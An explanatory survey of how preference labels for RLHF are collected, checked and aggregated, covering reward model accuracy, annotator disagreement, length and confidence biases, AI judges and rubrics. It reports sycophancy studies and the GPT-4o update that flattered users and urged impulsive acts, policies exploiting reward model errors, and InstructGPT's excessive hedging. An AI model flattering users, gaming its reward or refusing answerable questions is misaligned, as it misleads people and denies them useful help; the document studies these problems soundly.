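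Some very large datasets have brought almost no benefit. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public sources, and kept 26 million after people and models checked them. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the small initial set didn't improve the reward model. With checked data, about 290,000 pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters, on average across six benchmarks.

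How annotators checked the pairs also made a large difference. The initial reward model averaged 71.0 on the benchmarks. The average rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 3.2 points when they also had guidance for each pair, a search engine for facts and AI tools for tasks such as running code. A project with a fixed budget may therefore gain more from giving its annotators time and tools than from collecting more quick judgements.

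The benefit of extra labels grows slowly, which is encouraging for languages with few annotators. IndoPref's 4,099 pairs are a tiny fraction of Meta's 1.4 million for Llama 2, but the gap in usefulness should be much smaller than the gap in size. This depends on the base model understanding the language well enough to learn from the pairs, and on the pairs covering the kinds of requests users will make.

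### Why an accurate reward model can train a poor policy

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons it has not trained on, counting how often it gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred. InstructGPT's researchers divided their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on labels from four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the contractors in their training data 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6%. Since the contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, there was little room for a higher figure.

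This kind of accuracy is useful for best-of-*n*, where the reward model only has to put the best answer first. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores predicted best-of-*n* results well but PPO results less well. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that score improvements from about 80 to over 90 on the original RewardBench often came with no gain on seven newer benchmarks.

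Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose a policy usually writes one of three answers, and one reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 while another scores them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Both rank the answers correctly, so both have perfect accuracy. But training with the first would change the policy very slowly, because the best answer scores barely higher than the worst. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that low variance in the rewards of a policy's likely answers makes training slow, however accurate the reward model is.

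In their main experiment, another reward model replaced the annotators, and the policy was Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. The researchers trained five reward models on the same prompts but varied the share of prompts whose candidate answers came from the policy itself, taking the remaining answers from UltraFeedback. They put all the scores on the same scale before comparing them.

| Prompts with the policy's own answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Reward variance |
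|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.62 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.44 |
| None | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |

The last reward model would rank first on a benchmark made from UltraFeedback's answers, although it was the worst at judging the answers it would score in training. Razin and colleagues found that reward models like this one, accurate on outside answers but not on the policy's own, trained policies poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation. This is more direct evidence for on-policy preference data than experiments that also change the reward model's starting point or prompts. The table also suggests that a mixture is sensible, because using outside answers for a quarter of the prompts lowered accuracy on the policy's answers by only 0.4 points and raised it on UltraFeedback's by ten points.

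The researchers also built a perfectly accurate reward model that gave different answers very similar scores. It improved the policy more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. Across all six reward models, including this one, the policy's improvement after one pass through the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.40 with accuracy, and 0.94 with a combination of the two. Six models are too few to conclude from the negative correlation that accuracy is harmful. Accuracy matters more in longer training, when an inaccurate reward model is more likely to make the policy worse. When the researchers tested four public reward models on several policies, the best reward model also varied by policy.

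Raychev and colleagues similarly found that more accurate judges did not always train better policies. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on existing stories at every size, but in seven of eight comparisons, the policy with the higher peak rating was trained with a judge that gave only a verdict. Among successive versions of one reasoning judge, the version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the later one with 82.3%.

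These results are less certain than those of Razin and colleagues. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. The 32-billion-parameter judge that rated the policies gave verdicts without reasoning, and may have shared preferences with the smaller judges of the same type. A different model compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred the one from the verdict-only side in 42, which is too close to half to settle the matter.

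A developer can avoid relying on any one measure by training a small policy with each promising reward model and having people compare the policies' answers. This costs more than running a benchmark, but it tests each reward model on the answers that training with it produces.

### Renewing the labels

Even a reward model trained on the policy's own answers becomes outdated as the policy improves. At the start of training, annotators may mostly choose between a clear answer and a confused one. Later, nearly all the answers are clear, and they may differ mainly in subtle factual errors that the early labels hardly cover. Reinforcement learning also pushes the policy toward answers with unusually high scores, some of which are high only because the reward model is wrong. New labels on these answers can correct the reward model before the policy produces too many like them.

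Ouyang and colleagues described their second and third steps as a cycle of collecting comparisons on the best current policy, training a new reward model, and then training a new policy. Meta followed this cycle more closely for Llama 2, collecting comparisons in weekly batches, whereas most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from SFT models.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of dividing the same total movement *d* into *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by

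$$b\,d\log k$$

Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, so a developer would get much of the benefit from the first few rounds. The formula is a prediction from one-round experiments, and it must fail at some point because it predicts unlimited gains from ever smaller rounds. But later work by Wolf and colleagues, described in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), found the same general pattern: retraining on new feedback slowed over-optimisation, and each round helped less than the one before.

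Some researchers try to keep the reward model current during a single training run. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes frequent, lightweight updates that use information from the changing policy. These updates may help the reward model adapt as the policy's answers change, but people still have to judge some of the new answers for the scores to reflect human preferences.

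In a volunteer project, this affects when to collect labels as much as how many to collect. A single large event can collect thousands of comparisons, but they will all be between outputs of models that exist on that day. If the organisers can bring back some of the same volunteers after the first round of reinforcement learning, even a smaller second batch can reveal which behaviours the policy has learned from the reward model's mistakes.

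## Error, bias and real disagreement in crowd labels

InstructGPT's contractors disagreed with one another on about 27% of comparisons. Some of these disagreements were probably slips, and a developer can reduce the effect of such random errors by collecting more labels for each comparison and taking the majority. More labels won't solve the problem if annotators want different things, have no firm preference, or mostly choose the wrong answer.

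| Cause | Example | What more labels do |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | an annotator overlooks a false date | mistakes cancel out |
| Systematic bias | most annotators trust the more confident answer | the wrong choice looks more certain |
| Real difference | one person wants a religious answer and another a secular one | the size of each group becomes clearer, but the split remains |
| Unsteady preference | one person chooses A on Monday and B on Thursday | repeats show how firm the preference is, if there is one |

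A dataset with one label per pair can't separate error, bias and real disagreement. Ouyang and colleagues paid for only one label for most of InstructGPT's comparisons to save money. To find disagreement, a developer needs several people to judge the same pair. To find unsteady preferences, the developer needs to ask the same person twice, and to find a shared bias, the developer needs to check the answers by a more reliable method.

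### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose that every pair has one right answer, that each annotator finds it with probability *p*, and that their mistakes are independent. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed 72.6% of the time. On these assumptions, each of them was right about 84% of the time. A majority of three would be right with probability

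$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 0.93$$

and a majority of five would reach 97%.

The separate group of contractors, who only evaluated the finished model, agreed with each other more often, 77.3% of the time. This is surprising because they had not taken the screening test. They may have been more accurate, judged easier pairs or shared more habits, and we can't tell which from the agreement rate alone.

The calculation fails when annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose that in 10% of pairs the wrong answer is so persuasive that each annotator has only a 20% chance of choosing correctly, and an 84% chance in the other 90%. Two annotators would still agree 72.6% of the time.

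| Labels per pair | Majority right on ordinary pairs | Majority right on misleading pairs | Majority right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 20% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 10% | 85% |
| 9 | 99% | 2% | 90% |

Extra labels improve overall accuracy but make the majority label less accurate on the pairs where annotators need help. Even a very large crowd could not exceed 90% accuracy. Training on these majority labels would also consistently push a reward model to score persuasive wrong answers highly.

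Agreement rates also need comparing with chance, since two people who choose at random between two answers agree half the time. Chance-corrected measures therefore use

$$\frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

where *c* is the agreement expected by chance. With *c* at 50%, InstructGPT's 72.6% becomes 0.45. The measures differ in how they estimate *c*, which matters when one label is rare. Suppose two annotators each mark 5% of answers as refusals and agree on 95% of all answers. Cohen's kappa, the most familiar measure, puts chance agreement at 90.5% and gives 0.47. Gwet's AC1, an alternative designed for such cases, puts it at 9.5% and gives 0.94. Neither can detect a shared mistake, because annotators who all make the same mistake agree perfectly.

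### People who change their minds

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a test of chat models that had access to personal details about their users. Participants from Prolific, a site for recruiting paid research subjects, compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

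This is very little evidence. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the true rate could plausibly be from 57% to 79%, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some changes may have been to a tie. But they were judging answers to their own questions, so they didn't have to guess what the user wanted, and the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences. People might be even less consistent about answers that are more alike.

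Someone who has a steady preference and acts on it 80% of the time would repeat a choice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. The result is therefore what a 20% rate of flipped labels would produce. Flips make a preference look weaker than it is. If 90% of people really prefer answer A, the share of labels in its favour is

$$0.9\times0.8 + 0.1\times0.2 = 0.74$$

A still wins, and a developer who knew the flip rate could recover the 90% figure. Estimating it with the same precision would take about six times as many labels as it would without flips. A developer who didn't know the flip rate couldn't distinguish these labels from those of a crowd with a steady 74% preference for A.

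In the Bradley-Terry model, the flips reduce the gap between the two answers' scores from 2.2 points to 1.0. This is a fairly mild problem for reinforcement learning because a developer can partly make up for smaller gaps by weakening the KL penalty.

Some labels may not come from a stable preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research to argue in *Position* that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people answered the same political questions almost at random when interviewers repeated them months later. People often give an answer to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

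Ghafouri and colleagues recommend treating labels differently according to what produced them. Developers should exclude or give less weight to answers from people with no preference, and be cautious with preferences people formed on the spot. If the wording or layout of a task produced the answer, they should fix the task. Repeating a question doesn't detect every problem, because one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive, and both may answer consistently.

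In two existing datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions rather than cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. This shows that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the remaining ones were right. If some groups found the questions harder or less familiar, removing inconsistent people could also remove a real point of view. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have steady preferences when one answer is clearly better. Their argument is more convincing for value-laden questions, such as whether an answer is politically neutral.

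### Length and confidence

Longer answers tend to win comparisons, but the difference in length can be small. In the dataset examined in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which RLHF greatly amplified such a slight length bias. But some of the preference for longer answers is reasonable. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often like long answers for their explanations and evidence, and that some users ask for detail.

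*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems to separate the effect of length from that of quality. Each problem had a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a wordy correct answer, averaging 184, 171 and 477 words. An unbiased reward model would choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was concise or wordy. An older model from OpenAssistant did much better when it was wordy. Several newer models did worse when it was wordy, and sometimes preferred the shorter wrong answer. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that correcting one bias can push training towards another.

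Confidence is more troubling than length because it can hide mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowd workers marked the errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The workers missed factual errors, especially in the assertive answers. They also marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased.

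Other workers rated the answers' assertiveness and overall quality, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that an assertive tone caused the higher quality ratings, since an answer's quality may make it sound more assertive. The missed errors are better evidence that tone affects judgments, because sounding confident doesn't make a false statement true.

Reward models show a similar bias against caution. When Fein and colleagues added an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers, the five models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored a wrong answer higher without a warning than with one. A reward model that penalises doubt even when it is justified can train a policy to sound certain.

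### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should correct them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for its source in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of crowd workers' preferences (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and then predicted the workers' choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. The workers also favoured truthful answers.

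In a second experiment, users stated one of 266 misconceptions. Crowd workers, who could not look anything up, chose between an answer that corrected the user and one that agreed convincingly. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The test was severe because the researchers had used a reward model to pick each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts. Such answers are rare in ordinary use, but reinforcement learning can make them common.

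Agreeing with the user is often appropriate, as when the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study of three datasets for Meta, therefore used a language model both to rate how far each answer agreed with the user and to judge whether the user's claim was valid. On 299 examples, the model's judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority human judgment 92% of the time.

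| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user's claim was valid, so the researchers reject the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally like flattery. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and a disadvantage of 2.3 points in Community Alignment. The datasets differ in their prompts, models and annotators, so it's unclear which difference mattered.

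Sharma and colleagues also found only a modest effect, but a modest effect can still matter. Excluding ties, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 59% of HH-RLHF pairs, close to the 62% bias that reinforcement learning magnified in the example of the invented sources. A reward model may also learn to reward agreement in general from examples in which the user happened to be right.

### The GPT-4o rollback

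OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the problem reached ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

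The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also thinks the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Before the release, automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and chose to trust the users' response. The user trial relied partly on thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, much like the new training signal. If users reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in a trial too, so a larger trial would only have made the misleading result look more certain.

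OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed one change at a time, so we don't know how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let testers' concerns block a release even when user trials look good.

### What quality checks can catch

Screening can remove applicants who can't do the task. But the test for InstructGPT's contractors partly measured how often they agreed with the researchers, so it also favoured people with similar opinions. Training annotators can also bias labels towards the researchers' preferences. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged so much. When a user asked what would happen if a cannonball hit a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict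 the result. Crowd workers usually dislike caution, but the instructions had probably made the contractors favour it too much.

Instructions can still direct attention to things people would otherwise skip. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, workers who first checked answers for specific errors gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely. This suggests asking annotators about factual accuracy before asking which answer they prefer.

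Test questions have answers that the developer already knows. Hosking and colleagues included pairs in which one answer belonged to a different prompt, and workers rated that answer lower more than 97% of the time. Workers on the same project still missed errors in confident answers, so people who pass an attention test can still be biased. To test for bias toward confident answers, a developer needs pairs in which the more confident answer is wrong.

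Strict checks can remove much of a small dataset. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or odd behaviour. It then used only 291 pairs with strong preferences to train and test its reward model.

Repeated labels reduce random error, but repeating every pair may be wasteful. An annotator who is right 84% of the time provides about 0.36 bits of information per label. Three labels on three different pairs provide 1.07 bits, whereas three labels on the same pair provide about 0.70 because their information overlaps. When new pairs are easy to produce, a developer can spread most labels over different pairs and repeat only a sample to measure disagreement. Repeats are more valuable in a test set, where each label has to be trustworthy.

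Developers can also give more weight to reliable annotators. If mistakes are independent, the best weight for someone who is right with probability *p* is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An annotator who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so a single 90% annotator outvotes two 70% annotators. But annotators' true accuracy is unknown, and developers often estimate it from how often each person agrees with the others. This works for random mistakes. When people differ in their values, however, it lowers the weight of anyone with a minority view, and when most people share a bias, it lowers the weight of those who don't share it.

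Annotators who secretly ask a chatbot can defeat several of these checks. OpenAssistant's moderators could search written replies for a chatbot's typical phrases, but a preference label contains no text to search. Someone who copies a good chatbot's choices may pass every test question and look unusually reliable. If many annotators use the same chatbot, they share its biases, and weighting by agreement would then give their labels more weight. Unusually fast answers and choices that match a particular model's too closely can be warning signs, but careful people may also work quickly or agree with the model. Paying for speed or offering prizes makes cheating more tempting, and the organisers of the Basque arena had to deal with dishonest participants.

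### Checking comparisons from users

Most of these checks are impractical for comparisons made by a product's users. A company can't easily put test questions into their conversations or ask them to judge the same pair again. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two answers from models of different quality. A user who reads them carefully should choose the better model's answer more often than a user who clicks at random. They model the chance of this choice as

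$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

where *μ* is how often a careful user would prefer the better model, and *η* is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If *μ* is 74%, a fully attentive user should choose the better model in 37 of 50 comparisons, a half-attentive user in 31 and a random clicker in 25. Chance alone often changes such a count by three or four, so a company would need many comparisons from each person. An algorithm estimates everyone's attentiveness from these choices, and the company removes the least attentive users' labels.

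Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. A reward model supplied the attentive choices, and the rest were random. In four settings, training on labels from the most attentive 80% of users raised the trained model's win rate against the starting model by one to six percentage points. When both answers came from the same model, filtering didn't help because attentive users and random clickers looked alike.

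The simulation did not include careful users with unusual tastes. Someone who reads closely but prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look inattentive, and the method would discard their labels. Attentive users who enjoy flattery would pass, so this kind of filter would not have solved OpenAI's problem.

### Whose preferences count

Who provides the labels matters even if every label is careful and consistent. In a survey of OpenAssistant's volunteers, 89.1% of respondents identified as male, but only about 2% of the volunteers responded. Kilcher and colleagues advertised the survey on the project's channel on Discord, a chat service, and expected active contributors to be more likely to reply. Volunteers also contributed very unequally, so the share of labels from men could be higher or lower than the survey suggests. Even so, the volunteers were clearly unlike the general public.

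A developer can give more weight to people from under-represented groups, but this makes the result less precise. Suppose 240 men and 30 other people each judge a pair, and the developer wants the two groups to count equally. Each label from the smaller group then counts eight times as much as one from the larger group, and the result is only about as precise as one from 107 people split evenly between the groups. Weighting also can't correct for an unusual sample. Women who volunteer for an open-source AI project may have more in common with its male volunteers than with most other women.

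InstructGPT was influenced by what OpenAI's customers asked for as well as by the people who labeled the data. Ouyang and colleagues noted that a customer might want a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible, which may not be good for them.

The main argument for averaging everyone's preferences is practical, since a product needs some default behaviour for a new user. An average gives each person's label the same weight and reduces random error. Dividing the labels among twenty groups leaves each group with a twentieth of the data on average, so a developer could easily mistake noise for a difference in values. Averaging is also reasonable when a question has a factual answer. If 30% of annotators believe a false date, the developer has no reason to preserve their view.

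The argument for keeping differences is strongest when people want different things for good reasons, as Meta's survey for Community Alignment found in all five countries. In such cases, reinforcement learning on pooled labels favors the majority's answer rather than producing an average one. Suppose 60% of people want a secular reply to a message about grief, 40% want a religious one, and the starting model writes each kind half the time. A reward model would learn to score the secular reply 0.41 points higher. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy would then write the secular reply 98% of the time, so the 40% would almost never get the reply they wanted. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first note on the rollback, that one default can't suit all of the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week.

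Ouyang and colleagues suggested giving a minority group's labels more weight when a text particularly affects that group, or training models that can adapt to different groups. But adapting to individuals can make sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. People also don't always want a personal answer. Under ordinary instructions, participants in the memory study preferred the answer that used their personal details in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without them in 41.9%. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore recommend checking that people have steady preferences before adapting a model to them.

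Developers can decide after collecting the data whether to average the labels or look for groups with different preferences, as long as the dataset records each person's labels separately under an anonymous identifier. They can't reweight the labels or look for such groups if the dataset contains only the majority's choice for each pair.

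## AI judges in place of the crowd

A developer who can't afford a crowd can use an AI judge, a language model that reads a prompt and two candidate answers and outputs a preference label. Lambert notes that many teams new to RLHF avoid collecting human labels by using feedback from models or ready-made reward models.

### How a model produces a preference label

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) includes the instructions for its AI judge, GPT-4o. These describe the task and the criteria for a good answer, then present the user's prompt and two answers, A and B. For summaries of Reddit posts, the criteria are essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style, with more weight on the earlier ones. The judge has to write a short reason and choose A or B, even if the answers seem equally good. A developer can also include a few examples that people have already judged.

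An AI judge's verdict can depend on which answer comes first, so Liu and colleagues, who built Skywork-Reward-V2, put the answers in random order. They also asked several models, each more than once, and combined the verdicts to reduce the effect of any one model's biases.

An AI judge can compare answers in place of people, but people still have to decide what counts as better and check the judge's verdicts against their own. A developer who put style before accuracy would get different labels for the same summaries than one who put accuracy first. *Claude models explained*, an article by Toloka, which sells training data, gives Anthropic's constitution as an example of written criteria. Anthropic uses this statement of principles for its Claude models to help generate preference rankings. The practice grew out of Anthropic's 2022 research on Constitutional AI, in which a model revised its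 own answers according to written principles and then produced preference labels for reinforcement learning.

### How human labels guided the judges for Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu and colleagues took their 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Fewer than 20 people annotated the data, so they could check only a small part of it. The researchers used the human labels to guide the models that checked the rest.

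The first stage had eight rounds and covered just under a million pairs. Language models described each task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good answer needed. For some pairs, annotators corrected these notes and judged the answers. They could use search engines and chatbots but had to make the final decision themselves. The researchers called the results gold labels.

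They then trained a reward model on labels from AI judges and tested it on the gold labels to find its weaknesses. For each gold-labelled pair, let *p* be the probability the reward model gave to the answer people preferred. If *p* was 0.5 or less, they took eight similar pairs from the unchecked data. Otherwise they took 8(1 − *p*) pairs, rounded up, which is four when *p* is 0.6 and one when it is 0.9. AI judges labelled these pairs after seeing up to eight similar examples with gold labels. One human label could therefore influence many AI labels, mostly on the kinds of question the reward model got wrong.

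The second stage covered tens of millions of pairs without further human labelling. The researchers trained a separate reward model on the gold labels alone. A pair passed the final filter only if its original label agreed with this gold model and with either the best reward model from the first stage or the AI judges. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models had kept and 92% of the reversals they had proposed. With two older reward models as the filter, the figures were 71% and 60%.

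An early version of the project, with 16 million pairs, shows how much the human labels contributed. The table gives the average benchmark scores of reward models trained on the data available after the eighth round.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Unchecked | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models alone | 74.2 |
| Filtered by models alone, with rejected labels reversed and added | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
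| Filtered with human guidance, with rejected labels reversed and added | 83.0 |

The human-guided data also included the gold labels themselves, so better guidance for the AI judges may not explain the whole gap. But more data didn't make up for poor labels. A reward model trained on nearly all the popular public preference datasets combined scored 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset. With checked data, scores kept rising as the dataset grew, and the largest gains came in the second stage, which added the most pairs.

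The new reward models also produced better policies. After SFT, a Llama 3.1 8B model averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks. Reinforcement learning with the team's older 8-billion-parameter reward model lowered this to 31.6, while the new one raised it to 40.9. AI models judge the answers in these benchmarks, so the scores are only indirect evidence that people would prefer the new policy.

### Sending people only the doubtful pairs

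Xu and colleagues tried to save human effort by asking people to check only labels that were likely to be wrong. GPT-4o labelled every pair of answers, and the researchers trained a reward model on its labels. If the reward model then scored the rejected answer higher than the preferred one, the label conflicted with the general pattern in the data and was more likely to be a mistake. The researchers automatically reversed the labels with the most extreme conflicts and sent those with less extreme conflicts to people.

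For the next round, the researchers trained a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and the GPT-4o labels that best fitted the pattern. To save more effort, they ran these rounds on a quarter of the data, then used the final reward model to label the whole dataset.

They tested the method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which has 161,000 pairs, and on 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. It used human labels for about 9,700 of the HH-RLHF pairs (6%) and 6,500 of the summary pairs (7%). Accuracy on test pairs rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% on HH-RLHF, and from 78.8% to 88.0% on the summaries. The researchers then trained models with DPO and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their answers with those of a model trained only with SFT.

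| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o and randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o and targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

No annotators took part in the experiment that produced these savings; the "human" labels came from the existing datasets. The researchers trained a reward model on all the original labels, then reversed those that conflicted with its predictions (25% in HH-RLHF and 20% for the summaries). They used the resulting labels both as the annotators' answers and as the standard for measuring accuracy.

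The reversals made the labels fit a pattern that a reward model had already learned, so another reward model could probably learn them from fewer examples. Making the reversals also required every human label in the dataset. They improved the trained models; with the original labels, the all-human win rates were 51.0% and 59.4%. Some of the reversed labels were presumably mistakes, but others may have been minority preferences. A project with real annotators would have to deal with both, and might need far more than 6% or 7% of the labels.

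The method can also miss mistakes that GPT-4o makes consistently. If GPT-4o always prefers the longer answer, the reward model will learn to do the same, and none of those labels will look doubtful. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the labels that fit the pattern best, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data and is meant to detect only major disagreements. Liu and colleagues' method is safer in this respect because it finds the reward model's errors by comparing its choices with human labels.

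### How human and AI labels compare

For Skywork-Reward-V2, each human label took between 10 seconds and five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over about nine months. In an example budget, Liu and colleagues assume $0.50 for a human label and $0.05 for a label from a guided AI judge, so $50,000 would buy either 100,000 human labels or a million AI labels.

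They also had people and models label the gold pairs again and measured how often the new labels matched the old ones.

| Who judged | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| AI judges with human curation and similar gold examples | 93% | 84% |

The comparison favours the combined methods because the gold labels came from people who had used AI tools themselves. Still, it suggests that people's advantage over unaided AI judges is larger on subjective questions. The researchers found that models were more efficient and reliable than people at judging maths and code, which many annotators don't know well enough to check.

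If mistakes were random, the cheaper labels would be the better purchase. On the objective questions, an 81% accurate label provides about 0.30 bits of information and a 75% accurate one about 0.19, so AI judges, at a tenth of the price, would provide six times as much information per dollar. But when Liu and colleagues had AI judges filter new data without human guidance, the reward model's score rose by only 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 points when people did the filtering. The AI judges' mistakes were probably not random. Many of the labels they checked had also come from models, so another model's opinion may have added little.

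A model can apply the same criteria to a million pairs without getting tired, and it can be very reliable on a narrow question, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found when they had one identify inappropriate agreement with users. But asking a model repeatedly can't remove a bias that affects all its verdicts. Liu and colleagues found strong biases that differed from one model to another. Even when they combined their judges into a panel, it scored lower than their best trained reward model (75.7% against 79.8%) on a benchmark of choices by Chatbot Arena's visitors, though it did better on two benchmarks of factual and technical correctness.

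AI judges also tend to favour long answers and answers from their own family of models. Xu and colleagues therefore told Claude to prefer concise answers, and chose it as the final judge because GPT models had supplied the training labels. Careful checking can reduce such biases. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style, the best earlier open reward model picked the better answer 54.0% of the time. A Skywork-Reward-V2 model about a ninth of its size did so 86.5% of the time.

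AI judges can label far more pairs than people can, but the labels may still cover a narrow range of preferences. Over 95% of Liu and colleagues' pairs were in English, and AI judges are often weaker in low-resource languages. The team prioritized objective and uncontroversial pairs, discarded those that annotators couldn't decide, and acknowledged that its guidelines might miss minority preferences. Developers still have to ask people to find out how many would prefer a religious reply when a message is about grief.

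### Automatic checks and rubrics

Some rewards need no preference labels. A program can compare a maths answer with the known result, run tests on code, or, in Lambert's example, check that every sentence of a poem starts with "g", but a poem that passes may still be dull. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature about people who train AI to do their own jobs, explains that financial analysis and advertising copy have no such objective test. AI companies therefore pay professionals to write rubrics, which are detailed lists of what a good answer must contain. A judge model can check an answer against each item, and the developer can turn the results into a reward. Rubrics work better for tasks whose requirements an expert can specify in advance, such as legal memos, than for jokes or personal advice. They can also help when several answers are equally good, as when a user asks for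 a colour of the rainbow. On such questions in RewardBench 2, two rubric-based reward models scored about 90%, compared with 84% for the best Skywork model. People still have to write or approve the rubrics, and a policy may learn to satisfy every item without giving useful answers.

### What people are still paid to do

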